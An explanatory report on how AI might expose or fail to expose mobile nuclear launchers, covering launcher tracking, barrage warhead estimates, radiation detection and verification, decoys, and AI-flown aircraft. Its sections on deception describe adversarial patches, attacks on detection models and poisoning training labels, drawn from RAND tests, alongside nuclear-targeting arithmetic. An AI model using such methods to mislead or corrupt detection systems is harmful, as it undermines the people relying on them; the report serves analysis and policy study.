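In June 2018, Stewart revealed that the US military was working on such a search. His sources included American officials who spoke anonymously because the research was classified. They told him that several programmes were exploring how AI could help predict the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. With enough warning, the United States could try diplomacy, destroy the missile on the ground or prepare to intercept it.

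One programme included a pilot project on North Korea. Its software looked for patterns and anomalies in large amounts of data, including images from radar that could penetrate storms and leaves. It ran on a commercial cloud service that American intelligence agencies used. Budget documents showed plans to extend the work to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups.

The Trump administration proposed to more than triple one programme's budget, to $83 million for the following year. That is far less than the tens of billions of dollars for the radar satellites in the 2007 study, which suggests the programme would rely mostly on data from existing sensors.

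An official told Stewart that the military was already testing an early prototype for tracking launchers, but he described the research as "in its infancy". Some officials thought that parts of it could be ready in the early 2020s. In an interview for Texas Standard's *The Pentagon will use artificial intelligence to find nuclear missiles*, Stewart compared the system to a long-term weather forecast because it was meant to predict where launchers would go as well as find them.

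If such a forecast could narrow a launcher's next hiding place from 50 possible tunnels to five, satellites could watch those five ten times as often. But the software would have to learn from peacetime movements. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an enemy may never practise all its tricks in peacetime, so nobody could be sure that the software would work in a war. There are also no past cases of launchers dispersing before a nuclear war to check its predictions against.

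Little about the programme has become public since. When Fetter and Sankaran described it in December 2024, the Reuters report was still their only source. They also mention Project Maven, an American project begun in 2017 that used algorithms to find targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria, and the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which the United States tested software that could notice troops gathering near a border. These projects show that the Pentagon has kept investing in similar methods, but they are weak evidence that it can find a hidden nuclear launcher. Drones in Iraq and Syria faced little opposition, and an invading army is much harder to hide than a launcher.

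### Where the launcher could be when the warhead lands

An attacker that finds a launcher still has to hit it. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher on the road at noon and the next image arrives at 12:30. At 40 kilometres per hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its noon position. This is an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, four-fifths the size of Greater London.

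Roads can greatly shrink the search, because a heavy launcher cannot drive through marshes, dense forest or steep hills. If there were only one suitable road, the launcher would have to be somewhere along 40 kilometres of it, which a drone could check quickly. Every junction adds another road to check, and a launcher that can leave the road may be almost anywhere in the circle.

The circle within which the launcher could be also keeps growing while the weapon is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Cruise missiles would need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. An attacker could respond with a barrage, landing enough nuclear warheads to destroy the launcher anywhere in that circle.

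The table shows how many warheads that might take if the flight lasts 25 minutes, the launcher drives at 40 kilometres per hour from the moment the attacker loses sight of it, and each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The 3-kilometre radius is a round number for illustration. The warhead counts are minimums because they ignore misses and, in open country, the gaps between circular blasts.

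| Last known position | Possible distance at impact | Area | Warheads for a single road | Warheads for open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact at the moment of firing | 17 km | 870 km² | 6 | 31 |
| 30 minutes old at firing | 37 km | 4,200 km² | 13 | 150 |
| 4 hours old at firing | 177 km | 98,000 km² | 59 | about 3,500 |

Better surveillance can move the attacker from the bottom row of the table to the top, but no further. Even if the attacker tracks a launcher perfectly until the moment of firing, the launcher can still move during the missile's flight, so the attacker needs 31 warheads for each launcher in open country. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate from several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or drive across country. At 31 warheads per launcher, an attack on China's 132 mobile intercontinental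 launchers would take about 4,100 warheads, more than twice the number of strategic warheads Russia has deployed.

These numbers apply only if the launcher moves. A parked crew that gets no warning could lose its launcher to a single accurate warhead. Russia has satellites that detect missile launches, and China reportedly does too, so their crews might get enough warning to drive away, though North Korean crews might not. Even a warned crew needs time to start the engine and leave the hiding place, and each minute of delay reduces the distance it can travel by two-thirds of a kilometre.

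The attacker could also shorten the flight. Over 6,000 kilometres, a normal ballistic missile takes about 25 minutes and a hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides through the upper atmosphere, takes about 19. A ballistic missile on a lower path can arrive two to four minutes sooner than the glide vehicle. A 15-minute flight would let the launcher move only 10 kilometres, and a barrage of open country would take at least 12 warheads.

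A more radical solution would be to send the launcher's new position to the missile in flight. In the 1980s, the American Pershing II missile already carried a warhead that could steer as it fell. But the United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, according to Fetter and Sankaran, because an enemy might block the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot change course after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight. To use live tracking, the United States would have to build and deploy a large number of new long-range missiles.

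Armed drones that waited near the launchers could cut the flight time to a few minutes. Fetter and Sankaran describe several American projects for uncrewed aircraft that could get through strong air defences, but they considered the projects to be at an early experimental stage in 2024. Such an aircraft would also have to survive over Russia or China long enough to find its target, and its arrival could alert the launcher crews.

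### Which countries' launchers are most exposed

The Foreign Policy Research Institute is more optimistic about the search than Fetter and Sankaran. Its study argues that many sensors together could expose mobile missiles, though no single sensor will. A searcher might use satellite images, drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from spies. AI would direct these sensors and combine the results. The institute also expects fast progress because most of the technology comes from commercial companies.

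This partly addresses the problem of launchers hiding in tunnels, because a satellite does not have to see inside if a driver carries a phone or a spy reports which tunnels a unit uses. But the study supports its forecast mainly with comparisons to business, such as Uber's combination of maps, phones and payments. Unlike launcher crews, Uber's drivers want the company to know where they are. The study also does not estimate how often a launcher would be detected or how long a searcher could follow it.

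Fetter and Sankaran agree that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch, but they doubt that this would be enough against a capable opponent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked the same as a common lorry from the outside. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran expect Russia and China to be able to counter surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are less sure that either country would feel safe enough not to add more missiles.

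The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because the Foreign Policy Research Institute is most worried about smaller nuclear powers such as Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea has about one-eightieth of China's land area, so the same satellites could watch it much more closely. Its enemies can also fire from nearby. If a missile arrived five minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could have travelled only 3.3 kilometres, and one nuclear warhead could destroy nearly everything within that radius. An attacker using conventional weapons would need a far more exact position, or a weapon that could find the launcher on its own.

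## Detecting a warhead by its radiation

A satellite picture of a launcher does not show whether its missile carries a warhead, or whether that warhead is nuclear. Only about a third of China's mobile intermediate-range launchers have a nuclear role, and an attacker that could not identify the nuclear ones would have to destroy them all. Arms inspectors who count launchers cannot tell how many warheads the owner keeps in storage. Detecting the radiation from warheads could help with both problems, but only at close range.

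### Why warheads emit radiation and why it fades

Uranium and plutonium nuclei are unstable, and occasionally one ejects a small fragment and becomes a different element. The new nucleus often releases its leftover energy as a gamma ray, which is like light but far more energetic. Each kind of nucleus produces gamma rays at its own set of energies, so an instrument that measures those energies can identify the material. Some plutonium nuclei also split on their own and release neutrons. *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (Medalia, 2009), a report for the US Congress, lists both gamma rays and neutrons among the signs of weapon material.

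The radiation spreads in all directions, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Air absorbs some of it, and shielding weakens it further. A detector has to distinguish what remains from natural background radiation, which comes from soil, buildings and outer space.

Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a detector counts *B* background particles per second and *S* from the warhead. The warhead's signal exceeds the normal fluctuations of the background by three standard deviations after about

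t = 9B/S² seconds

Since *S* falls with the square of the distance, the time needed rises with the fourth power. A detector that needed 3 seconds at 30 metres would need more than eight hours at 300 metres, and the background would change in the meantime.

*Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) estimates that detectors could pick up ordinary unshielded warheads from tens of metres away. A satellite 500 kilometres up would receive a signal 100 million times weaker than a detector at 50 metres would, even before the atmosphere absorbed nearly all of it. Better software could not make detection from orbit possible, because a program that recognised a signal one hundredth as strong would extend the range only tenfold, to hundreds of metres.

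### The Black Sea experiment

The range of these detectors became a political question in the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and the United States argued that nobody could verify such a limit. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the director of one Soviet institute claimed he could detect warheads from kilometres away, and that the head of another wanted to prove him wrong.

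Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which arranged a test with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser Slava off Yalta with one nuclear cruise missile in a launcher above the deck. American and Soviet teams then ran seven experiments.

The five American physicists placed a germanium detector on the launcher, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Germanium detectors measure gamma-ray energies very precisely, but this one was small and had to be within about a metre of the warhead to identify it. A KGB officer enforced a 10-minute limit, but the team collected about 24 minutes of data by adding "setup and calibration periods". *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) reports that the measurements clearly showed gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials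 that power nuclear weapons.

Two Soviet helicopters searched for neutrons instead, with detectors covering 2.5 square metres. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) divided the ship into ten zones and counted a detection in any zone whose reading exceeded the background by three standard deviations. From about 30 metres away, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts per second above the background, well over the threshold of 2.5. A zone at one end of the ship also just reached its threshold, and the team marked it as a "maybe". From about 76 metres, the helicopter only just detected the missile, whose zone gave 2.9 counts per second against a threshold of 2.7.

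Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect the warhead. One was a large gamma-ray detector on a vessel that passed alongside the cruiser. Cochran's team concluded that this detector had registered the ship but could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from that of the ship's steel. The other instrument was on shore, too far away to detect the warhead.

The test therefore supported the estimate of tens of metres, not the claim of kilometres. It was also easier than a real search, because the warhead was in an exposed, unshielded launcher and the Americans knew exactly where to put their detector.

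### Separating a threat from everything else that is radioactive

Detection is harder from a vehicle driving through a city, because the background radiation changes from street to street. Building materials contain natural radioactive elements, and rain washes more of them out of the air. Radioactive materials used in hospitals and factories can also trigger alarms. Machine learning can help by modeling the normal background and identifying which radiation patterns come from which source.

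One method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), learns a few typical background spectra. A spectrum is a count of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. The software tries to reproduce every new measurement by adding the background spectra together in different amounts. It then tries again with the spectrum of a known source in the mix. The alarm score is

2 × (misfit without the source − misfit with it)

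where the misfit measures how improbable the data would be under each explanation. Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give an example with caesium-137, a common industrial source. It scored 36.8, against an alarm threshold of 21.6.

This works badly if the background differs from the training data. When Jones and colleagues trained the standard version on measurements from Washington, D.C., and ran it on data from rural New Mexico, it raised many false alarms. Their new version relearns the background every ten minutes from recent measurements. It also raised many false alarms at first, but adapted after one update. During a day of measurements that included rain, it raised far fewer than the standard version.

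They also tested it on measurements from vehicles in towns and the countryside. The vehicles passed four sources at six distances, eight times at each distance, with the software set to allow one false alarm per hour. The new version detected sources from further away than two older methods did, except for naturally occurring materials, which it was worse at detecting. Eight passes is a small sample, though. A detector that missed three passes in ten on average would still have a 6% chance of detecting the source on all eight.

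The gain in range is probably modest. In simulations with cobalt-60, another industrial source, the new version found half of the sources at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.53, while the standard version needed 4.62. If the background is much stronger than the source and the measuring time stays the same, this lower threshold extends the range by about 14%.

In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (2026), Bachleda, Minar and colleagues stacked several seconds of spectra into an image and trained neural networks to recognise sources in it. They trained the networks on 300 simulated drives past medical, industrial, natural and nuclear sources, and tested them on another 300. Each drive lasted about an hour. The table compares their best network with standard NMF.

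| False alarms allowed | Sources detected by the network | Sources detected by NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 per hour | 43% | 42% |
| Fewer than 1 per 4 hours | 21% | 33% |
| Fewer than 1 per 8 hours | 16% | 30% |

With the loosest limit on false alarms, the network correctly identified 31% of the nuclear sources, compared with 21% for NMF. But it did worse than NMF overall when the limit was stricter, and a strict limit matters most to a police force or an army with hundreds of detectors. If each detector gave one false alarm per hour, 100 detectors would produce 2,400 a day.

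These percentages describe performance in a simulation, not on a real street. Its designers made the sources weak so that existing methods would find only about half of them at one false alarm per eight hours. But the scoring was generous, because any alarm within 80 seconds of the closest approach counted as a detection. At one false alarm per hour, that window would contain a random alarm about 4% of the time.

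Neural networks may add little where physicists already know the spectra well. *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025) finds that a statistical method consistently identifies materials from simulated spectra better than machine learning does. It recommends machine learning as an alternative when measuring conditions are uncertain.

### Networks of detectors

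Connecting several detectors makes it easier to recognise a false alarm. Rain raises the readings across a whole district, while a lorry carrying a radioactive source raises them at one junction after another. Software that compares the readings can use this difference to dismiss the rain and estimate where the lorry is heading. Researchers have studied such networks in simulation (*Simulations of Sparse Static Detector Networks for City-Scale Radiological/Nuclear Detection*, 2024) and with real sensors (*Characterization of precipitation-induced radon progeny deposition events using a city-scale sensor network*, 2025).

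A network of detectors can monitor a border crossing, a port or a city's main roads, but it cannot cover a hostile country. Even if every detector had a range of 76 metres, the longest in the Black Sea experiment, covering North Korea would take more than 6 million of them, and someone would have to install them without being caught.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Radiation detectors are much more useful when the weapon's owner lets the inspector come close. Arms treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers, which leaves out warheads in storage. Inspectors have sometimes used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear (Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser, *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, 2021). This is relatively easy to agree on, because a non-nuclear object has no warhead design to protect.

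Confirming that an object is a warhead is harder, because the measurement could reveal secrets. Fetter and von Hippel found no sensitive design information in the Black Sea spectrum, but the spectrum did show that the Soviet Union had reused uranium from its production reactors. Cochran says that Russian weapons laboratories later disputed that the spectrum was harmless. Scientists at the US Lawrence Livermore laboratory had also compared it with a library of American designs to identify the type of warhead.

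An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes how it takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The test often compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors could choose the template at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on deterrence would keep real warheads on its deployed missiles.

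The inspector still has to trust the barrier's answer, and the owner has to trust that it records nothing else. Neither can check every part of a modern computer chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built to avoid this problem. It has no digital processing and uses about 500 electronic parts large enough to examine one by one. It sends neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive in two short periods. Neutrons of different energies travel at different speeds, so each period corresponds to a range of energies. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons in the first range and few in the second.

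The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was about six times the combined measurement uncertainty. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness was placed in the beam to stop inspectors from calculating the object's composition from the measurements. Kowitt and colleagues measured these ratios in a laboratory, but the objects were simple plates, and they used data only from the two days when the neutron source was stable. They have not yet tested the device with plutonium or with fakes that imitate a warhead's shape.

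They also describe a way to guard against tampering. The inspectors supply *n* copies of the equipment, and the owner takes apart all but two. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that exactly those two survived would be 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies.

Chinese researchers have proposed using machine learning to avoid needing a template. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a neutron source makes the object's uranium emit more neutrons, and a plate with a random pattern of holes scrambles their paths before they reach the detectors. A neural network trained on simulated readings from real and fake warheads then classifies the scrambled reading as coming from one or the other.

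The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the system can distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the underlying study tested the method only in simulation and published no error rate. The study also deliberately counted loose uranium as "real" if it had the same mass and enrichment as the uranium in a warhead. The method is therefore better described as a check for enough weapon material than as proof of a working weapon. Both sides would also have to trust the computer that runs the network, a problem Kowitt and colleagues tried to avoid.

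### From inspection to surveillance

Belyaev and colleagues write that the Soviet helicopter system had already inspected several NATO ships in 1978 and 1979, and had detected nuclear weapons on some American ones in the Mediterranean. People at the institute that built the system later told Cochran that its crews could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. Both claims come from the system's developers, and the US Navy's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons.

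The same instrument can therefore be used to reassure a treaty partner or to spy on a rival, depending on who controls it and what it records. Machine learning makes the records more valuable. Cochran wrote in 2011 that the American measurement from the Slava was the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead. An inspector who could keep such spectra could train search software on real examples, which a barrier that showed only "pass" or "fail" would prevent.

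Even well-trained software would need a detector close to the warhead. A drone near enough to measure a mobile launcher's radiation would already have found the launcher. An attacker could still use the measurement to determine whether the missile was nuclear, and so whether destroying it would weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate.

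## Hiding and deceiving when machines do the searching

The owner of a hidden weapon can respond to a better detector. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, finds it implausible that a country would do nothing while its second-strike capability became vulnerable. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them lower, jammed the radar and dropped chaff, which produces false echoes. Whether AI favours the searcher or the hider depends on how well such responses work against detectors that learn.

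| Response | What the owner does | Examples | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the signal | Makes the real weapon harder to sense | Quieter pumps, camouflage nets | More missed detections |
| Adding false signals | Makes other things resemble the weapon, or floods the sensors with noise | Inflatable launchers, underwater loudspeakers | More false alarms and more data to sort |
| Corrupting the data or the model | Makes the software misread what the sensors collected | Mislabelled training images, patterns that exploit the model's errors | Wrong scores that the owner has chosen |
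| Changing behaviour | Uses the weapon in ways the model has not seen | New routes, hiding places and timing | Predictions that no longer hold |

China's armed forces are working on all four, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Chinese companies sell camouflage that works against cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and full-size inflatable decoy radar vehicles with moving parts. Chinese military researchers have listed ways to pollute an enemy's data and plant hidden faults in its models, and other analysts recommend unexpected manoeuvres.

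In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of military units. Its opponents, who had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, revealed their own positions and lost more than half of their firing units. The explanation for the result comes from the winning commander, and the exercise involved artillery, so it is weak evidence of how well decoys would protect a nuclear launcher from satellites.

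### Why learned detectors can be misled

A learned detector relies on whatever features distinguished launchers from everything else in its training images. If most of those launchers stood on concrete, the presence of concrete may raise the score. A launcher under a net in a snowy forest would then lack some of the features the model learned to use. The model would still return a score, even though it had not been trained on images like this one. A launcher crew can exploit this weakness by doing something new, even if it knows nothing about the model.

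Someone who knows the model can also calculate how each part of an image affects the score. In a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, changing any one of them by 1% might move the score by 0.001. Random 1% changes to all of them would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06. Changes chosen to push the score in the same direction would move it by about 3. A person would barely notice either set of changes.

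In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. With full knowledge of the network, they cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. Then, acting as an attacker without the training data or the network's design, they built a substitute network and attacked that. The same alterations cut the original network's accuracy to 18%.

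An enemy can also interfere before training. If it changed the labels on enough launcher images to "lorry", a model trained on them would mistake launchers for lorries. Changing the labels would require access to the searcher's files, but the enemy could influence the training data without a break-in, for example by letting satellites photograph its launchers with a distinctive cover that it planned to remove in a war.

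### A test with a Jeep and a drone

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a printed pattern could hide a real vehicle. They drove a Jeep through a remote area of desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). They placed patches with colourful patterns designed to confuse three detection models on the Jeep and along its route. They assumed the hider knew everything about the models, which is the best case for the hider.

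Adding the patches digitally cut detection to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a model mistake the Jeep for two objects, but they stopped working above roughly that height because the camera could no longer make out the patterns. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which is too big to put on a launcher.

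They also calculate that, if errors in successive frames are independent, even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the software recognise a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. But successive frames look alike, so the real gaps could be much longer, and a satellite that returned every few hours would provide no video. The 100-foot limit is also specific to this camera. A sharper one would resolve the patterns from further away, so the patches might work beyond that distance.

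A simulation with radar images gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues digitally added the bright echo of a small metal reflector to radar images of military vehicles. A model's combined score for locating and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. A searcher could recover from a trick this way in a long conventional war, but a country carrying out a nuclear first strike might not discover the trick until the surviving missiles were launched.

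The tests covered only attempts to hide a target, not the use of decoys. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective than specially designed patterns.

### How decoys multiply an attacker's aim points

Suppose a country parks 100 real launchers and 400 decoys in the open. An attacker knows where all 500 objects are, and each warhead destroys its target. If the attacker's detector cannot tell launchers from decoys, the attacker needs 500 warheads to destroy every launcher. With only 100 warheads, it would destroy 20 launchers on average. A perfect detector would reduce the number of warheads needed to 100.

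A more realistic detector might recognise 90% of the launchers and mistake 10% of the decoys for launchers. The table shows what happens if the attacker lowers its threshold. It assumes independent errors and the same bell-curve model as the earlier submarine example.

| Detector | Launchers targeted | Decoys targeted | Aim points | Chance that no launcher survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 100 | 400 | 500 | 100% |
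| Imperfect, strict threshold | 90 | 40 | 130 | below 0.01% |
| Imperfect, lower threshold | 99 | 163 | 262 | 37% |
| Imperfect, very low threshold | 99.9 | 280 | 380 | 90% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

With the strict threshold, the imperfect detector saves 370 warheads but leaves an average of ten launchers intact. That might be enough for an attacker that wanted to limit the damage from retaliation. An attacker that wanted a 90% chance of destroying every launcher would need 380 warheads, so the detector would save it only 120.

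Decoys matter most when the real launchers are parked. If the launchers were driving across open country, the attacker might need 31 warheads for each, as in the earlier barrage example. The 100 launchers alone would then require 3,100, which is already more strategic warheads than Russia has deployed. Decoys that were also moving would raise the total to 15,500.

The decoys have to look real to every sensor the attacker uses. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but reflect too little radar and lack a warm engine. If each decoy had an 80% chance of fooling each of three sensors (a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor), and these chances were independent, only 51% would fool all three, so the 400 decoys would add about 205 aim points. Convincing decoys may also need to move, transmit and travel with support vehicles, which would make them more expensive. They do not need to imitate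 a warhead's radiation, because no distant sensor could detect it.

Aircrews apparently mistook tanker trucks for Scud launchers in 1991. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) quotes the Gulf War survey's finding that both the infrared and radar signatures of some of these trucks were "impossible to distinguish" from those of real launchers. Today's sensors are much sharper and might be able to distinguish them.

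*AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) suggests using uncrewed vehicles to imitate missile submarines, and says that Russia is reportedly developing some. Such a decoy would have to produce a submarine's tones and, against active sonar, the echo of a much larger hull. To keep up with a missile submarine, which can patrol for months, it would also need far more energy than a battery-powered drone carries. Keeping the real submarine quiet is also demanding because, as Stefanick notes, it takes skilled technicians.

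### Geist's argument that AI helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) start from the hiding country's greater knowledge of its own launchers. It can record them with every kind of sensor, in any weather, and use the data to design and test decoys. A searcher has to train its models on whatever it can collect from a distance, some of which the hider may have faked.

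Machine learning could automate the faking. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the fakes are very hard to spot. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a military could use this method to fake radar or radio signals as well as photographs. The military could also add typical signs of fakery to its genuine signals, so that software designed to reject fakes would reject them too.

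Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans deceptions automatically a "fog of war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's 2023 book, describes it as combining faked media, false signals and radar deception. The idea remains largely theoretical. Geist and Blumenthal support it with computer-generated images rather than a test against military sensors. One of the images looks like a room but contains no recognisable object.

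Geist's book also argues that more data cannot guarantee a true picture of the battlefield. Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, explains the argument in a review. A searcher needs a way to decide which reports to disbelieve, and it cannot safely get one from the reports themselves, because the enemy may have faked them. More data also gives the computer more combinations to consider. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten objects in one satellite image with ten in the next, and about 13 trillion once a third image is added. Software can avoid checking every combination, but with three or more images, no known method quickly finds the best match in every case.

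Lin points out that this mathematical limit applies to the worst case. Ordinary searches may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. But approximations rely on assumptions, such as launchers staying on roads, and a hider can try to make those assumptions false.

A launcher crew may not realise that its vehicle gives off a trace that a secret enemy sensor can detect. A hider also cannot easily find out whether the enemy believes a deception. Geist and Blumenthal quote Paul Bracken, who wrote the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of mobile missiles, as saying that it is "hard to prove" deception will work.

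If Geist is right, deterrence would become uncertain but not disappear. An attacker could not be sure it had found every weapon, and a single missed one might destroy a city. The owner, meanwhile, would not know for certain whether its weapons were still hidden. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to make the world "more jittery", partly because each side would suspect that the other's efforts at openness were a trick. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist therefore argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never exposes retaliatory forces.

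A newer RAND report advises the US military to use AI for deception, according to a notice of the report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026). Geist co-wrote the report, so it does not independently confirm his view.

### Do AI's weaknesses protect nuclear forces?

In a 2019 exchange in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, Loss and Johnson's *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* argues that AI will not make possible a splendid first strike, one that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. There are few labelled pictures of mobile launchers and many of lorries, so a model trained for overall accuracy will tend to misclassify launchers as lorries. Engineers can add artificial launcher images to correct this, but the model may then misclassify more lorries as launchers. A vehicle's appearance also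 may not show whether it carries a nuclear missile. An attacker cannot rehearse a first strike against the real target, so it would have to trust simulations.

Some of these objections have weakened. The University of Missouri's search for air-defence sites worked well with few training examples, though it looked for fixed sites rather than launchers. Models have also improved much since 2019. The objection about rehearsal still holds because it does not depend on how good the models are.

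Kallenborn replied that AI's technical limits do not make nuclear forces safe. Human analysts can check a model's reports, other sensors and spies can supply missing information, and drones can take a closer look. And an attacker needs to know where all the weapons are only for a brief "window of opportunity," not all the time.

This argument is much stronger against small forces. If an attacker had an 80% chance of knowing where each launcher was on a given day, independent of the others, it would know the positions of all ten launchers in a small force on about 11% of days, or 39 days a year. With 100 launchers, it would almost never know all their positions on the same day.

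Decoys would make it hard for an attacker to know when it had found all of its enemy's launchers. An attacker that knew its enemy had ten launchers could count ten contacts and conclude that it had found them all. If the enemy also had decoys, only six of those contacts might be real launchers. Kallenborn accepts that AI is unlikely to threaten nuclear forces from day to day, and recommends decoys and false acoustic signals as protection. Loss and Johnson concede that a leader might consider an imperfect detector good enough to order a strike, especially if that leader trusted missile defences to stop the surviving missiles.

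### What dispersal costs in command and safety

A country that fears a first strike can spread its launchers out and keep them moving, but it then has less control over them. Loss and Johnson warn that a country with a small or vulnerable force might store warheads with its missile units or give commanders advance permission to launch. Either step would make the force harder to disarm but also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

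China would face this trade-off if it dispersed its whole force, because it stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. It could not retaliate with unarmed missiles, so it would have to send warheads out with the crews. It would then have to guard the warheads at many temporary sites and move them by road, risking crashes. Crews can stay hidden by keeping off the radio, but then headquarters would not know whether they had received an order or were still alive.

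Decoys also require commanders to keep an accurate record of which launchers are real. In the example above, an enemy that stole this record could cut its aim points from 500 to 100 without improving its detector.

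## AI aboard nuclear-capable aircraft

AI can also help fly the aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons. News reports about "AI-flown" warplanes often do not distinguish between four uses of AI, which the table lists separately.

| Use | Main example | Who is aboard | Publicly known nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software helps a crew | U-2 spy plane, 2020 | A pilot, who flies | None |
| Software flies the aircraft | X-62A, an experimental F-16 fighter, 2024 | A pilot, who can take over | None |
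| Uncrewed aircraft accompany a crewed one | Collaborative combat aircraft, in production | Nobody | None |
| A nuclear-armed aircraft flies with no crew | B-21 bomber, if the US Air Force adds the option | Nobody | The B-21 will have one with a crew; the Air Force has announced none without |

Nuclear-armed cruise missiles already fly without a crew but do not return. An uncrewed nuclear bomber would be new because it could wait in the air, turn back and land with its weapons still aboard.

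### From the U-2 to an AI-flown fighter

On 15 December 2020, software called ARTUµ operated the radar of a U-2, an unarmed American spy plane. *AI Copilot*, the U.S. Air Force's official account of the test, reports that the software controlled the radar and tactical navigation while the pilot flew. During a simulated missile strike, they shared the radar, with the software looking for enemy launchers and the pilot watching for hostile aircraft.

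ARTUµ had practised in more than half a million simulated runs, and its opponent was another computer program. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the test had put AI "safely in command" of a military system, which in this case was the radar. The Air Force did not publish how many launchers the software found or missed. The flight therefore showed that software could run a sensor in the air, but it is little evidence of how well the software would find a real mobile launcher.

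Other programmes let software do more of the flying. In 2022 a modified Black Hawk helicopter took off, changed its route and landed with nobody aboard, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* (2025). The US Air Force has also chosen software from Merlin Labs to keep its KC-135 tankers safe when something goes wrong. Bombers need tankers to reach distant targets, so this software could one day support a nuclear mission, but it would have no part in releasing a weapon.

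The X-62A went further because software flew it in mock combat. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, describes a flight with Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. The AI flew at more than 550 miles (885 kilometres) per hour against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet (300 metres) of each other. The X-62A had flown its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023 and about two dozen similar flights since. Copp reports that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but gives no scores.

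Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that people would always oversee the use of weapons, so his remark expressed confidence in the software rather than announcing a policy.

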